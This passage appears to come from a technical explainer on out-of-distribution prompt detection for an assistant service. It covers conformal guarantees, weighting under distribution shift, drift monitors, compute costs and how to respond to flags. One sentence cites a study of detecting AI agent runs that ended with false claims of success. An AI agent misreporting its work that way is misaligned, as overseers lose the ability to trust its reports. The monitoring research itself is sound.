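Small groups make this difficult. If 100 of the 1,000 calibration prompts are in other languages, the threshold for a 1% target is the highest of those 100 scores. The actual false-alarm rate for these customers then exceeds 2% for about 13% of calibration sets. With fewer than 99 prompts, the detector could not flag anything in that group. The groups also can't overlap, so a shop that wanted guarantees for four topics and five languages would need 20 groups, each with at least 99 prompts.

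Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow overlapping groups by fitting a threshold that depends on the input:

g(x) = sum of β_G over all groups G that contain x.

A delivery question in Spanish gets one amount for its topic and another for its language. The method chooses these amounts by minimising the pinball loss, which for a score s and an error rate a is

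- (1 − a)(s − g) if the score is at or above the threshold
- a(g − s) if it is below.

With a = 1%, the loss for a threshold that is too low is 99 times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. If more than 1% of a group's scores were above the threshold, raising that group's β would reduce the loss. The best fit therefore leaves about 1% of the scores in each group above it.

Fitting the threshold to the calibration examples alone does not work well with many groups. In simulations, coverage fell noticeably below the target when the number of fitted amounts was 5% to 10% of the number of examples. Gibbs and colleagues avoid this by including the new example in the fit and trying different values for its unknown score, which treats it in the same way as the calibration examples. Coverage in each chosen group is then at least 1 − a. If the scores vary continuously for any given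 input, it is also at most

1 − a + (number of groups) / [(n + 1) × (share of inputs in the group)].

The shop's message-sorting model has 1,000 calibration messages and a 90% target. If the shop names five groups, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of messages is between 90% and 95%. Coverage near 95% would mean larger prediction sets than necessary. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage.

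A guarantee for each group still holds when the groups' proportions change, because if every group has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, so does any mixture of them. Gibbs and colleagues extend this to a wider class of changes, described by functions that make some inputs more or less common. But *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the user must know precisely which kinds of change to expect, and that the stronger guarantee can produce larger prediction sets, which may be less useful. For users who can't name the changes in advance, Gibbs and colleagues offer a more flexible version that estimates coverage under a given change instead of guaranteeing the target.

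### When ordinary traffic changes

Suppose the shop opens in several new countries, and the share of prompts in other languages rises from 10% to 50%. With the original single threshold, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5.5% = 3%. The requests within each language are no more unusual than before, but the calibration set no longer reflects the mix of languages.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, define the weight of an input x as the density ratio

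w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which measures how much more common x is in the new traffic than in the old. For a prompt x with anomaly score s, the conformal p-value becomes

p = [w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration prompts with sᵢ ≥ s] / [w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over all calibration prompts].

If nothing has changed, every weight is 1 and this is the ordinary p-value. In the example, each of the 900 English calibration prompts has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each of the 100 others has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weights add up to 1,000. A new Spanish prompt that scores above every calibration prompt has a p-value of 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. If one of the 100 others scored at least as high as the new prompt, the p-value would be 10/1,005, just low enough to flag the prompt at a 1% target.

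With the correct weights, the false-alarm bound holds again on average over calibration sets. Prediction sets also require the relation between inputs and correct answers to stay the same, an assumption called covariate shift. A detector does not need this assumption because its score depends only on the prompt. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a similar weighting for label shift, in which the mixture of correct answers changes.

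Unequal weights make the threshold less stable. A common rule of thumb gives the effective sample size as

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For the shop, this is about 360, so the realised false-alarm rate varies roughly as much as it would with 360 unweighted calibration prompts.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the test data and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from the data. But each input had only five variables, while a prompt's embedding may have thousands of dimensions.

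### Estimating weights for prompts

The shop can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. If the classifier gives x a probability q of being new, the odds q/(1 − q) are proportional to w(x), and any constant factor cancels out of the p-value. The shop needs a sample of new prompts, but no labels for their answers. If q is exactly 1, the weight is infinite. This sometimes happened with a random forest in the wing test, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 0.99.

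Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt the method to multiple-choice questions. Their version works as follows.

1. An embedding model converts each old and new question into a list of 384 numbers.
2. A classifier learns to distinguish the old subject from the new one, and its odds, corrected for the number of examples of each kind, give the calibration weights.
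3. The method replaces the new question's own weight with a fixed number λ, normally 1.
4. It sets the threshold from the weighted calibration scores and builds the prediction set as usual.

If the subjects differ greatly, the new question's estimated weight can be much larger than all the calibration weights combined. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction would then include every possible answer, which guarantees coverage but is useless to the user. The fixed λ in step 3 often avoids this, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

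Lin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, under which coverage can fall below the target by an amount that depends on the total variation distance between the old and new scores. This distance is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. If the scores are independent, the weights are fixed, and the distance is 0.05, the lower bound for a 90% target drops to about 80%. Measuring the distance requires correct answers from the new subject. The proof also requires λ to be at least as large as every calibration weight, so the default of 1 is too small whenever a calibration question is more typical of the new subject than of the old one.

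The experiments used 17 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, with six possible answers per question. Lin and colleagues calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models from older families such as Llama 2 and Falcon. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had some pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and several models fell short on more than half of the pairs. The weighted method raised the median coverage of all 16 models and made the prediction sets modestly larger, but some pairs remained below 90%.

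The improvement was largest where ordinary coverage was lowest. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method responds to the shift instead of enlarging every set. But enlarging every set could produce the same pattern, because a pair with 60% coverage has much more room to improve than one with 95%. Comparing the method with a stricter unweighted threshold that gave sets of the same average size would distinguish the two explanations.

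### Weights that collapse

In the preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that estimated weights often fail on the embeddings of safety classifiers, which label a prompt as safe or harmful. A conformal layer turns the label into a prediction set, and the system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label.

Leong used 300 calibration prompts and a 90% coverage target for each of four classifiers. After a shift, Leong estimated the weights with logistic regression and limited them to between 0.1 and 10. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage the ordinary method lost and how many the weights restored. The jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety rules, came from public collections. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases of harmful prompts.

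| Classifier | Embedding dimensions | Jailbreaks: lost / restored | Paraphrases: lost / restored | Effective sample size (jailbreaks / paraphrases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 768 | 8.5 / 16.0 | 51.5 / 39.0 | 88 / 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 768 | 9.0 / 2.0 | 51.5 / 0.5 | 300 / 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4,096 | 35.0 / 2.0 | 71.5 / 1.5 | 300 / 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 3,584 | 22.5 / 7.5 | 72.5 / 0.5 | 300 / 300 |

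An effective sample size of 300 is a bad sign here because it means all 300 weights were equal, so they give no information about which calibration prompts resemble the new traffic. For three of the classifiers, the logistic regression separated the old embeddings from the new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of being new, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1.

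The system gave no warning that this had happened. Because Leong also fixed the new prompt's weight at 1, the collapsed weights still moved the threshold slightly, from the 90.3rd to the 93.0th percentile of the calibration scores. That accounts for at least part of the small gains in the table. The standard weighted method has no minimum weight and uses the new prompt's own estimated weight, so the same collapse would have put both labels in every prediction set and made the failure obvious.

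Two groups of prompts can be perfectly separable without a real shift, because in 768 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate 500 points, however they are divided. Leong tested this by randomly splitting ordinary prompts into groups of 300 and 200. On Text-Moderation's embeddings, the regression reached 94% accuracy on the prompts used to fit it, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was only 0.53, close to chance. Still, 30% of the weights fell to the minimum. DeBERTa's embeddings have the same number of dimensions and did not collapse in this test, so dimension alone does not explain the problem. Leong did not run the test on the two larger classifiers.

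Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with PCA before estimating the weights raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed at 128. The improvement for Llama Guard was also based on an effective sample size of only about 20. With that few calibration prompts, coverage would typically vary by about six percentage points from one calibration set to another.

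Leong describes the weighting as a heuristic without a coverage guarantee and lists several reasons for caution. All the calibration prompts were safe and all the prompts after the shift were harmful, so the experiment changed the mix of labels as well as the wording. Covariate-shift weights are not designed to correct for a change in label mix. Some of the paraphrases were refusals by the model asked to write them. Leong measured the coverage gain from PCA only on the jailbreak prompts and did not record how often the system abstained. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so coverage could have risen only because the system abstained more often.

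### Monitoring for a change

The operator has to detect a shift before correcting for it. One common method compares the scores in a sliding window of recent prompts with a fixed set of reference scores. It raises an alarm when the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, exceeds a threshold.

Leong tested a KS monitor on the four safety classifiers with five kinds of shift. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 test streams. In 86.8% of cases, the alarm came after the change and there was no alarm on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Most of the new prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were safe, so this was a large, artificial change. An alarm showed that the scores had changed, not necessarily that the classifier had become less accurate.

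Harmless variety in prompts can also cause false alarms. Leong calibrated the monitor for DeBERTa on one source of safe prompts, then tested it on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample reduced it to 2.6%. Creative writing caused most of the false alarms, even though Leong had removed the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe. Leong calls this experiment exploratory, and it covered only one classifier.

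A slow change is harder to detect than a sudden one. In a simulation, the KS monitor detected the change in at least 80% of streams only once 20% of prompts came from the new source. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts to raise an alarm. Its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic is unclear, because one of Leong's runs gave almost 100% and another gave 6.6%.

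#### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale is a monitor with a stronger theoretical basis. It works like the e-process for flagged prompts described earlier, but uses the size of each p-value and not just whether it falls below a threshold. The running total starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by

κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is exactly 1. With Leong's setting of κ = 0.3, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 7.5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.49. Frequent low p-values make the total grow.

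If each p-value remains uniform whatever the earlier ones were, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/a is at most a. Exchangeable scores meet this condition when the monitor ranks each score among all the scores so far and breaks ties at random, because each new rank is then independent of the earlier ones. With this ranking, however, prompts from the new source soon join the comparison set and make similar later prompts look more ordinary.

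Comparing every prompt with one fixed calibration set avoids this problem but weakens the guarantee, because the p-values depend on one another, like those in a batch. Leong uses a fixed set and says the proof does not cover reusing one. The method also runs 50 overlapping totals so that a long quiet period does not delay an alarm. Even with valid p-values, the method's bound would cover at most 50 prompts.

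In tests, at most 1% of unchanged streams raised an alarm. However, these streams reused the 500 reference scores, so the tests do not show how the monitor would behave on new ordinary prompts.

An alarm from a valid martingale is evidence against exchangeability, but it doesn't identify the cause, which might be a seasonal rise in questions about returns or several messages from the same conversation.

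#### Monitoring and adapting together

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 to extend conformal prediction to a stream of data without assuming exchangeability. Leong suggests it as future work because it would avoid collecting a batch of new prompts and estimating density ratios. But if the next prompt can come from any distribution, no method can bound the chance of an error on that prompt, so any guarantee has to be about performance over many prompts.

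According to Leong, WATCH (Prinster et al., 2025) uses weighted conformal test martingales to detect a change and also adapts to covariate shift as data arrive. An exact guarantee that relies on weights holds only if those weights are accurate, so the collapse in Leong's experiments would be a concern for any such method that estimates them from high-dimensional embeddings.

### When the embedding model changes

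The guarantee can also fail when the traffic stays the same. If the shop's provider updates the embedding model, new prompts get embeddings from the new version, while the reference and calibration scores still come from the old one, so the new and old scores are no longer exchangeable. Leong cites 2026 work by Sahoo and colleagues in which a small drift in embeddings made the accuracy of embedding-based safety classifiers collapse while the classifiers remained confident.

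A distance score can be sensitive to small shifts in the embeddings. Take the earlier example of a bell-shaped cloud in 1,024 dimensions, and suppose an update moves every embedding by a quarter of a standard deviation in each coordinate. The average squared distance would rise by 1,024/16, or 64, and a threshold that used to flag 5% of ordinary prompts would now flag about 40%.

If an update instead pulled every embedding 5% closer to the old average, false alarms would almost disappear, but the detector would miss more unsupported requests, and customers would have no reason to complain. The shop can fix either problem by re-embedding its reference and calibration prompts, then rebuilding the score and threshold. To do this, it needs to have kept the original texts and to know that the model changed. It can detect an update by embedding the same few texts every day and checking whether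 the results change.

### Which new prompts are ordinary?

A change in the traffic is harder to correct because the shop needs examples of the prompts that are now ordinary. If it starts selling skincare products, customers may ask whether a cream could cause a rash, and the detector should accept these questions because they are now in-distribution. If a partner site starts sending the shop people who want a diagnosis, the detector should still flag their questions, even though the embeddings may be very similar. Density ratios measure only how common each kind of prompt has become, so they cannot distinguish a new product line from a stream of unwanted requests.

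A detector weighted by all recent traffic would therefore accept both. With 1,000 calibration prompts whose weights add up to about 1,000, a new prompt with weight w has a p-value of at least w/(1000 + w). At a 1% target, the detector could not flag any kind of prompt that had become more than about ten times as common, however high its anomaly score. A kind of prompt that never occurred in the old traffic would have infinite weight and a p-value of 1. Lin and colleagues' fixed λ would avoid this limit in a detector, but it would lose the exact guarantee.

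Recalibrating on recent prompts causes a similar problem. If 2% of those prompts are requests for a diagnosis and these have the highest scores, a detector set to flag 1% of all prompts accepts half of the requests. If the requests make up 20% of the prompts, it accepts at least 95% of them.

If the shop tried to avoid this by recalibrating only on prompts that the detector accepted, each recalibration would exclude the most unusual ordinary prompts and lower the threshold further. Even if the traffic never changed, a detector with a 1% target would flag about 12% of the original ordinary traffic after twelve such recalibrations. It would also keep flagging the new questions about skincare.

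The detector was built to flag unfamiliar prompts, but to restore the guarantee, someone has to decide which of them the shop now supports and add a representative sample of those to the calibration data.

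## What does a detector cost to run, and what should follow a flag?

Computing an anomaly score usually takes far less work than generating an answer. The larger burdens are the staff time needed to choose ordinary examples and review flags, and the ordinary requests that false alarms leave unanswered.

### Scores from the model's own hidden states

A detector adds the least computation when it reuses hidden states that the language model computes anyway. For a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, a Mahalanobis score uses a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The matrix takes up 67 MB in 32-bit numbers, and applying it takes about 17 million multiplications. A 7-billion-parameter model needs roughly 7 billion multiplications to process one token, about 400 times as many.

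Li, Wang and colleagues measured the time that detectors add on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). One pass through the base model took 9.6 milliseconds (ms). The Mahalanobis distance added 3.6% to this, cosine distance 1.4% and their linear gate 1.5%. The linear gate needs only 4,096 multiplications, so most of its 0.14 ms was probably the fixed time needed to start another operation on the GPU. These figures exclude the search for the best layer, which happens once before deployment. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) reports that a detector of made-up answers, which also reads hidden states, adds about 2% to generation time.

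Refusing a flagged prompt before generating an answer can also save computing time. At 9.6 ms per token, a 200-token answer takes about two seconds, so the linear gate would save as much time as it uses by stopping one prompt in about 13,000. *AP-OOD* makes the same argument for its own detector and notes that the saving depends on how many inputs the detector flags. But the saving includes time not spent answering ordinary users whose prompts were refused by mistake, which should not count as a benefit.

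### Separate embedding models

A separate embedding model takes more compute because it has to process the prompt first. For a prompt of 50 tokens, an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters needs about 30 billion multiplications. Comparing the result with 40,000 reference embeddings of 1,024 dimensions takes only 41 million more, and storing those embeddings takes about 164 MB. Ten million embeddings would need 41 GB, whereas the Mahalanobis matrix stays the same size however many examples the operator uses to estimate it.

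In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) measured running times for a voice assistant on a smartwatch. Embedding an utterance took about 40 ms, and classifying it with logistic regression took less than 0.1 ms more. Small language models took about 180 to 1,660 ms to do the same job and were less accurate.

Ganguly and colleagues timed T3, their safety filter that uses three embedding models, on finished responses with an Nvidia H200 GPU. T3 took between 60 and 156 ms for batches of 8 to 64 texts, while Llama Guard took 677 ms for a batch of 8 and 2,676 ms for a batch of 32. Some of these timings may contain a copying error, because two of the methods have identical times for batches of 16 and 32.

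They also ran T3 inside vLLM, a widely used system for serving language models, where it checked each response about every 20 tokens as the model wrote it. This raised the total time from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds (1.5%) for 500 prompts and from 38.01 to 40.29 seconds (6%) for 5,000 prompts. Starting T3 took another 10 seconds each time.

The overhead was low because most of the checking ran while the GPU would otherwise have been idle. But the responses came from OPT-125M, whose 125 million parameters make it smaller than the 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model. Ganguly and colleagues chose it because it generates text quickly, which puts more load on the filter. A large model would generate text more slowly and need fewer checks per second, but it might also leave less of the GPU idle, so the 6% overhead may not carry over. A service that checks only prompts would need one check per request.

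### Methods that need more answers

Gupta and colleagues' dropout detector for medical models takes much more computation, because the model has to answer again each time the detector switches off more neurons. This can require 18 extra answers, six for each of three layers, and GPT-4o-mini has to compare each one with the original answer.

The detector stops testing a layer early if the answer changes, so familiar prompts, whose answers should be harder to change, tend to need the most computation. Within the limit of 30 neurons, the answers to ordinary eye-care questions changed 91% of the time at the first layer, 74% at the second and 56% at the third. Even if every change came at the first step, an ordinary question would need about seven extra answers on average. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) measured 4.3 seconds per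 answer for Llama 2 7B, the kind of model both medical models are based on. At that speed, seven answers in a row would take about 30 seconds.

An operator can shorten the wait by running a slow check while the model generates its answer. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) tested this on a 31-billion-parameter model, though with a check for conflicting instructions rather than out-of-distribution inputs. Checking the input in parallel raised the median response time by 17%, while reviewing the finished draft raised it by 48%. The drawback of a parallel check is that the model uses computing time on answers that an early refusal would have prevented.

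### Access to the model

Customers of a closed model usually receive only its text, so they can't use detectors that read its hidden states. This rules out the linear gate and the other scores in *SCOPE*, as well as Shaheen and Mendelson's detector based on sparse autoencoders. Gupta and colleagues' method needs even more access, because it switches neurons off while the model runs.

These customers can still use a separate embedding model, or run a small open model and read its hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses such an observer model to detect made-up answers from other models, and reports that this takes 60 to 198 ms per text on an A100. The same setup could score prompts, but it would measure how unusual a prompt is for the observer, which may differ from how unusual it is for the model that answers.

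The table compares the options. The timings come from different hardware and tasks, so only the large differences mean much.

| Source of the score | Needs access to the answering model's internals? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states the model already computes (Li, Wang and colleagues) | Yes | 0.1 to 0.4 ms |
| One embedding model (Schneider and colleagues) | No | About 40 ms |
| Three embedding models (Ganguly and colleagues) | No | 60 to 156 ms per batch |
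| Observer model (*Grounding Probes*) | No | 60 to 198 ms |
| Language model as classifier (Schneider and colleagues) | No | About 180 to 1,660 ms |
| Repeated answers with neurons off (Gupta and colleagues) | Yes | At least 7 answers on average |

### Collecting and keeping examples

The reference set can be fairly small. Ganguly and colleagues report that the one-class SVM version of T3 already had a high AUROC on most benchmarks with 500 safe examples, and that AUROC had largely levelled off at about 0.90 by 1,000. But AUROC measures only how well T3 ranks prompts, and T3 was helped by features that depend on the other prompts in the test batch. The calibration set may have to be larger, since a 0.1% false-alarm target needs at least 999 prompts.

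Someone also has to check that the examples are ordinary. For the smartwatch study, a research assistant labelled 3,030 utterances, then three researchers labelled the set again. All the annotators labelled 350 of the utterances, and their agreement on these was 0.759, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even people who know a service well can disagree about what a customer wanted.

Protecting privacy adds work. Schneider and colleagues replaced names, addresses and local businesses by hand before analysing the data. If the shop stores its calibration prompts with names replaced by placeholders, it has to make the same replacement in every new prompt before embedding it. Otherwise the new prompts would not be exchangeable with the stored ones.

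Storing hidden states can take a lot of space. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* kept the states of 96 tokens at all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, which took 24 MB per sample. At that rate, a million prompts would fill 24 TB. The last token's state at one layer takes only about 8 KB, or 8 GB for a million prompts. The original text, which the shop has to keep anyway, usually takes even less space.

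If the shop replaces the answering model, it has to rebuild a detector that reads that model's hidden states, but not one that uses a separate embedding model. Recalibration takes little computing time for most scores, since 10,000 prompts at 10 ms each take less than two minutes. For the dropout detector, 1,000 calibration prompts with eight answers each would take nearly ten hours at 4.3 seconds per answer, not counting GPT-4o-mini's comparisons.

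### Most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 0.1% are OOD. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 800 of the 1,000 OOD prompts and 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary ones, so only 7.4% of its flags are correct. If a person needs 30 seconds to read each flagged prompt, reading one day's flags takes about 90 hours.

The table shows how this changes with the detector and the traffic. The figures are again invented.

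| OOD share of traffic | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 80% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 100% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 60% | 600 | 999 | 37.5% |
| 5% | 1% | 80% | 40,000 | 9,500 | 80.8% |

When OOD prompts are rare, almost all flags are false alarms, even if the detector catches every OOD prompt. A stricter threshold helps much more than a higher detection rate, but it makes the detector miss more OOD prompts. For a day's logs, the operator can also control the false discovery rate directly, as described earlier.

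The operator can estimate the share of flags that are correct by reading a random sample. In the first case, a sample of 200 flags would contain about 15 correct ones, and the estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Reading every flag is worthwhile only if staff can still do something useful about each one.

False alarms also add up within a conversation. If a customer sends ten ordinary messages and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 9.6%, so a shop that ends the chat at the first flag would cut off nearly one in ten of these conversations.

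*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector and language-model judges on a related task, finding AI agthe runs that ended with a false claim of success. When the detector flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false claims, but half of its flags were wrong. The best judge found only 13% at the same flag rate, little more than the 10% that random selection would find. The paper concludes that neither method is precise enough to use without human review.

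### A second check for flagged prompts

A fast detector can pass the prompts it flags to a slower, more accurate model. In the first case above, the second model would examine 10,790 prompts instead of a million, which at four seconds each would take 12 hours of computing instead of 46 days. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true flags, 42% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the detection rate would fall from 80% to 72%.

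Zaera and colleagues tested a system of this kind on 6,492 real messages from a booking service. The first stage embeds each message and measures the error in reconstructing the embedding from a set of learned examples. If the error is high, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model chooses among the three most likely intents and "out of scope".

Sending every message to the larger model did not improve the overall F1 score, which was 0.850, compared with 0.852 to 0.857 when the model judged only the uncertain messages. Its out-of-scope decisions were also unreliable. When it judged every message, it caught 69.8% of the out-of-scope ones, and 50.8% of its out-of-scope labels were correct. Without fine-tuning, it caught only 40.3%, and about the same share of its out-of-scope labels were correct as before.

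Ganguly and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for safety, in which a reasoning model would examine the cases near the boundary. They did not test this, but they did try adding a language model's safety analysis to each prompt before embedding it, which lowered the AUROC of the one-class SVM version on OR-Bench from 0.93 to 0.86. They think the explicit safety labels made borderline but safe prompts look more like harmful ones.

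### Flagged requests in live services

No operator appears to have published results from a conformal or embedding-distance detector running on live prompts. Zaera and colleagues come close, since their intent classifier is in use, but they tested the out-of-scope step on stored messages.

The smartwatch study is the most detailed report on what happens to flagged requests in practice, although its assistant flags a request when the intent classifier's confidence is low. The watch, used mostly by people between 60 and 90, gives health reminders, answers general questions and can call for help in an emergency. Over six months, the assistant failed to match about 6% to 7% of requests to an intent. Schneider and colleagues removed duplicates and mid-dialogue replies, then sorted the rest.

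| What the flagged utterance was | Share of 3,030 | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Speech not meant for the watch, such as a television | 70.6% | Stay silent |
| A clear request for something the assistant supports | 24.1% | Carry it out |
| A clear request for something it doesn't support | 3.4% | Explain what it can do |
| An unclear request, or several at once | 1.9% | Ask a question |

Of the utterances that people did mean for the watch, 82% were clear requests for something it could do, so telling all these users that the assistant did not support their request would usually have been wrong.

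The best classifier for separating intended from unintended speech recognised 90% of the intended requests. An assistant that stayed silent whenever this classifier judged speech unintended would ignore one in ten of the real requests in this set, which could be serious on a device that calls for help. Schneider and colleagues tested only the choice of response, not whether better choices would have helped users get what they wanted.

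### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what a false alarm costs the customer. The shop has at least five options.

| Response | If the flag is wrong | If the flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| Log the prompt and answer it | The customer notices nothing | The customer gets an answer the shop did not want to give |
| Ask the customer to rephrase or clarify | The customer writes one more message | The customer may find a wording that passes |
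| Send it to another model | The answer may be slower or less specific | A more suitable system handles it |
| Send it to a person | The customer waits, and staff time is lost | Someone can judge the request |
| Refuse | The customer gets no help | The assistant stays within its scope |

In the first case above, there are about 12.5 false flags for every true one, so refusing flagged prompts is worthwhile only if an unwanted answer harms the shop more than 12.5 times as much as turning away an ordinary customer. That may be true of medical advice, but it is hardly true of an answer about warehouse jobs. If asking for clarification does a tenth as much harm as a refusal and prevents unwanted answers equally well, it is worthwhile when an unwanted answer does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a refusal.

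Asking the user to rephrase works best when only the wording is unusual. The customer who wrote "pkg says deliverd, nothing here??" can probably reword the message so that it passes. Someone who wants to track another company's parcel might also get past the detector on a second try, even though the request is no more acceptable than before.

A person is the better choice when either wrongly blocking a message or wrongly answering it could do harm. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that directs people who show signs of vulnerability to a specialist team. Separate input filters block requests for unauthorised products and all messages that are not in English. This simple language rule can exclude customers who write in other languages, whatever they ask for.

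The shop can use more than one response, because a conformal p-value allows several thresholds. It might refuse prompts with a p-value of at most 0.1% and only log those between 0.1% and 1%. With the figures in the earlier table, it would refuse 1,599 prompts a day, 600 of them correctly. Refusal would then be worthwhile if an unwanted answer did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The other 9,191 flags would include only 200 OOD prompts, so asking those customers to clarify would mostly bother people with ordinary requests.

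The shop can also use logged prompts to decide what to support next. Zaera and colleagues list extending the system's coverage as one possible response to out-of-scope requests. If many flagged prompts are about gift cards, the shop can teach the assistant to answer them and add examples to the reference and calibration sets.
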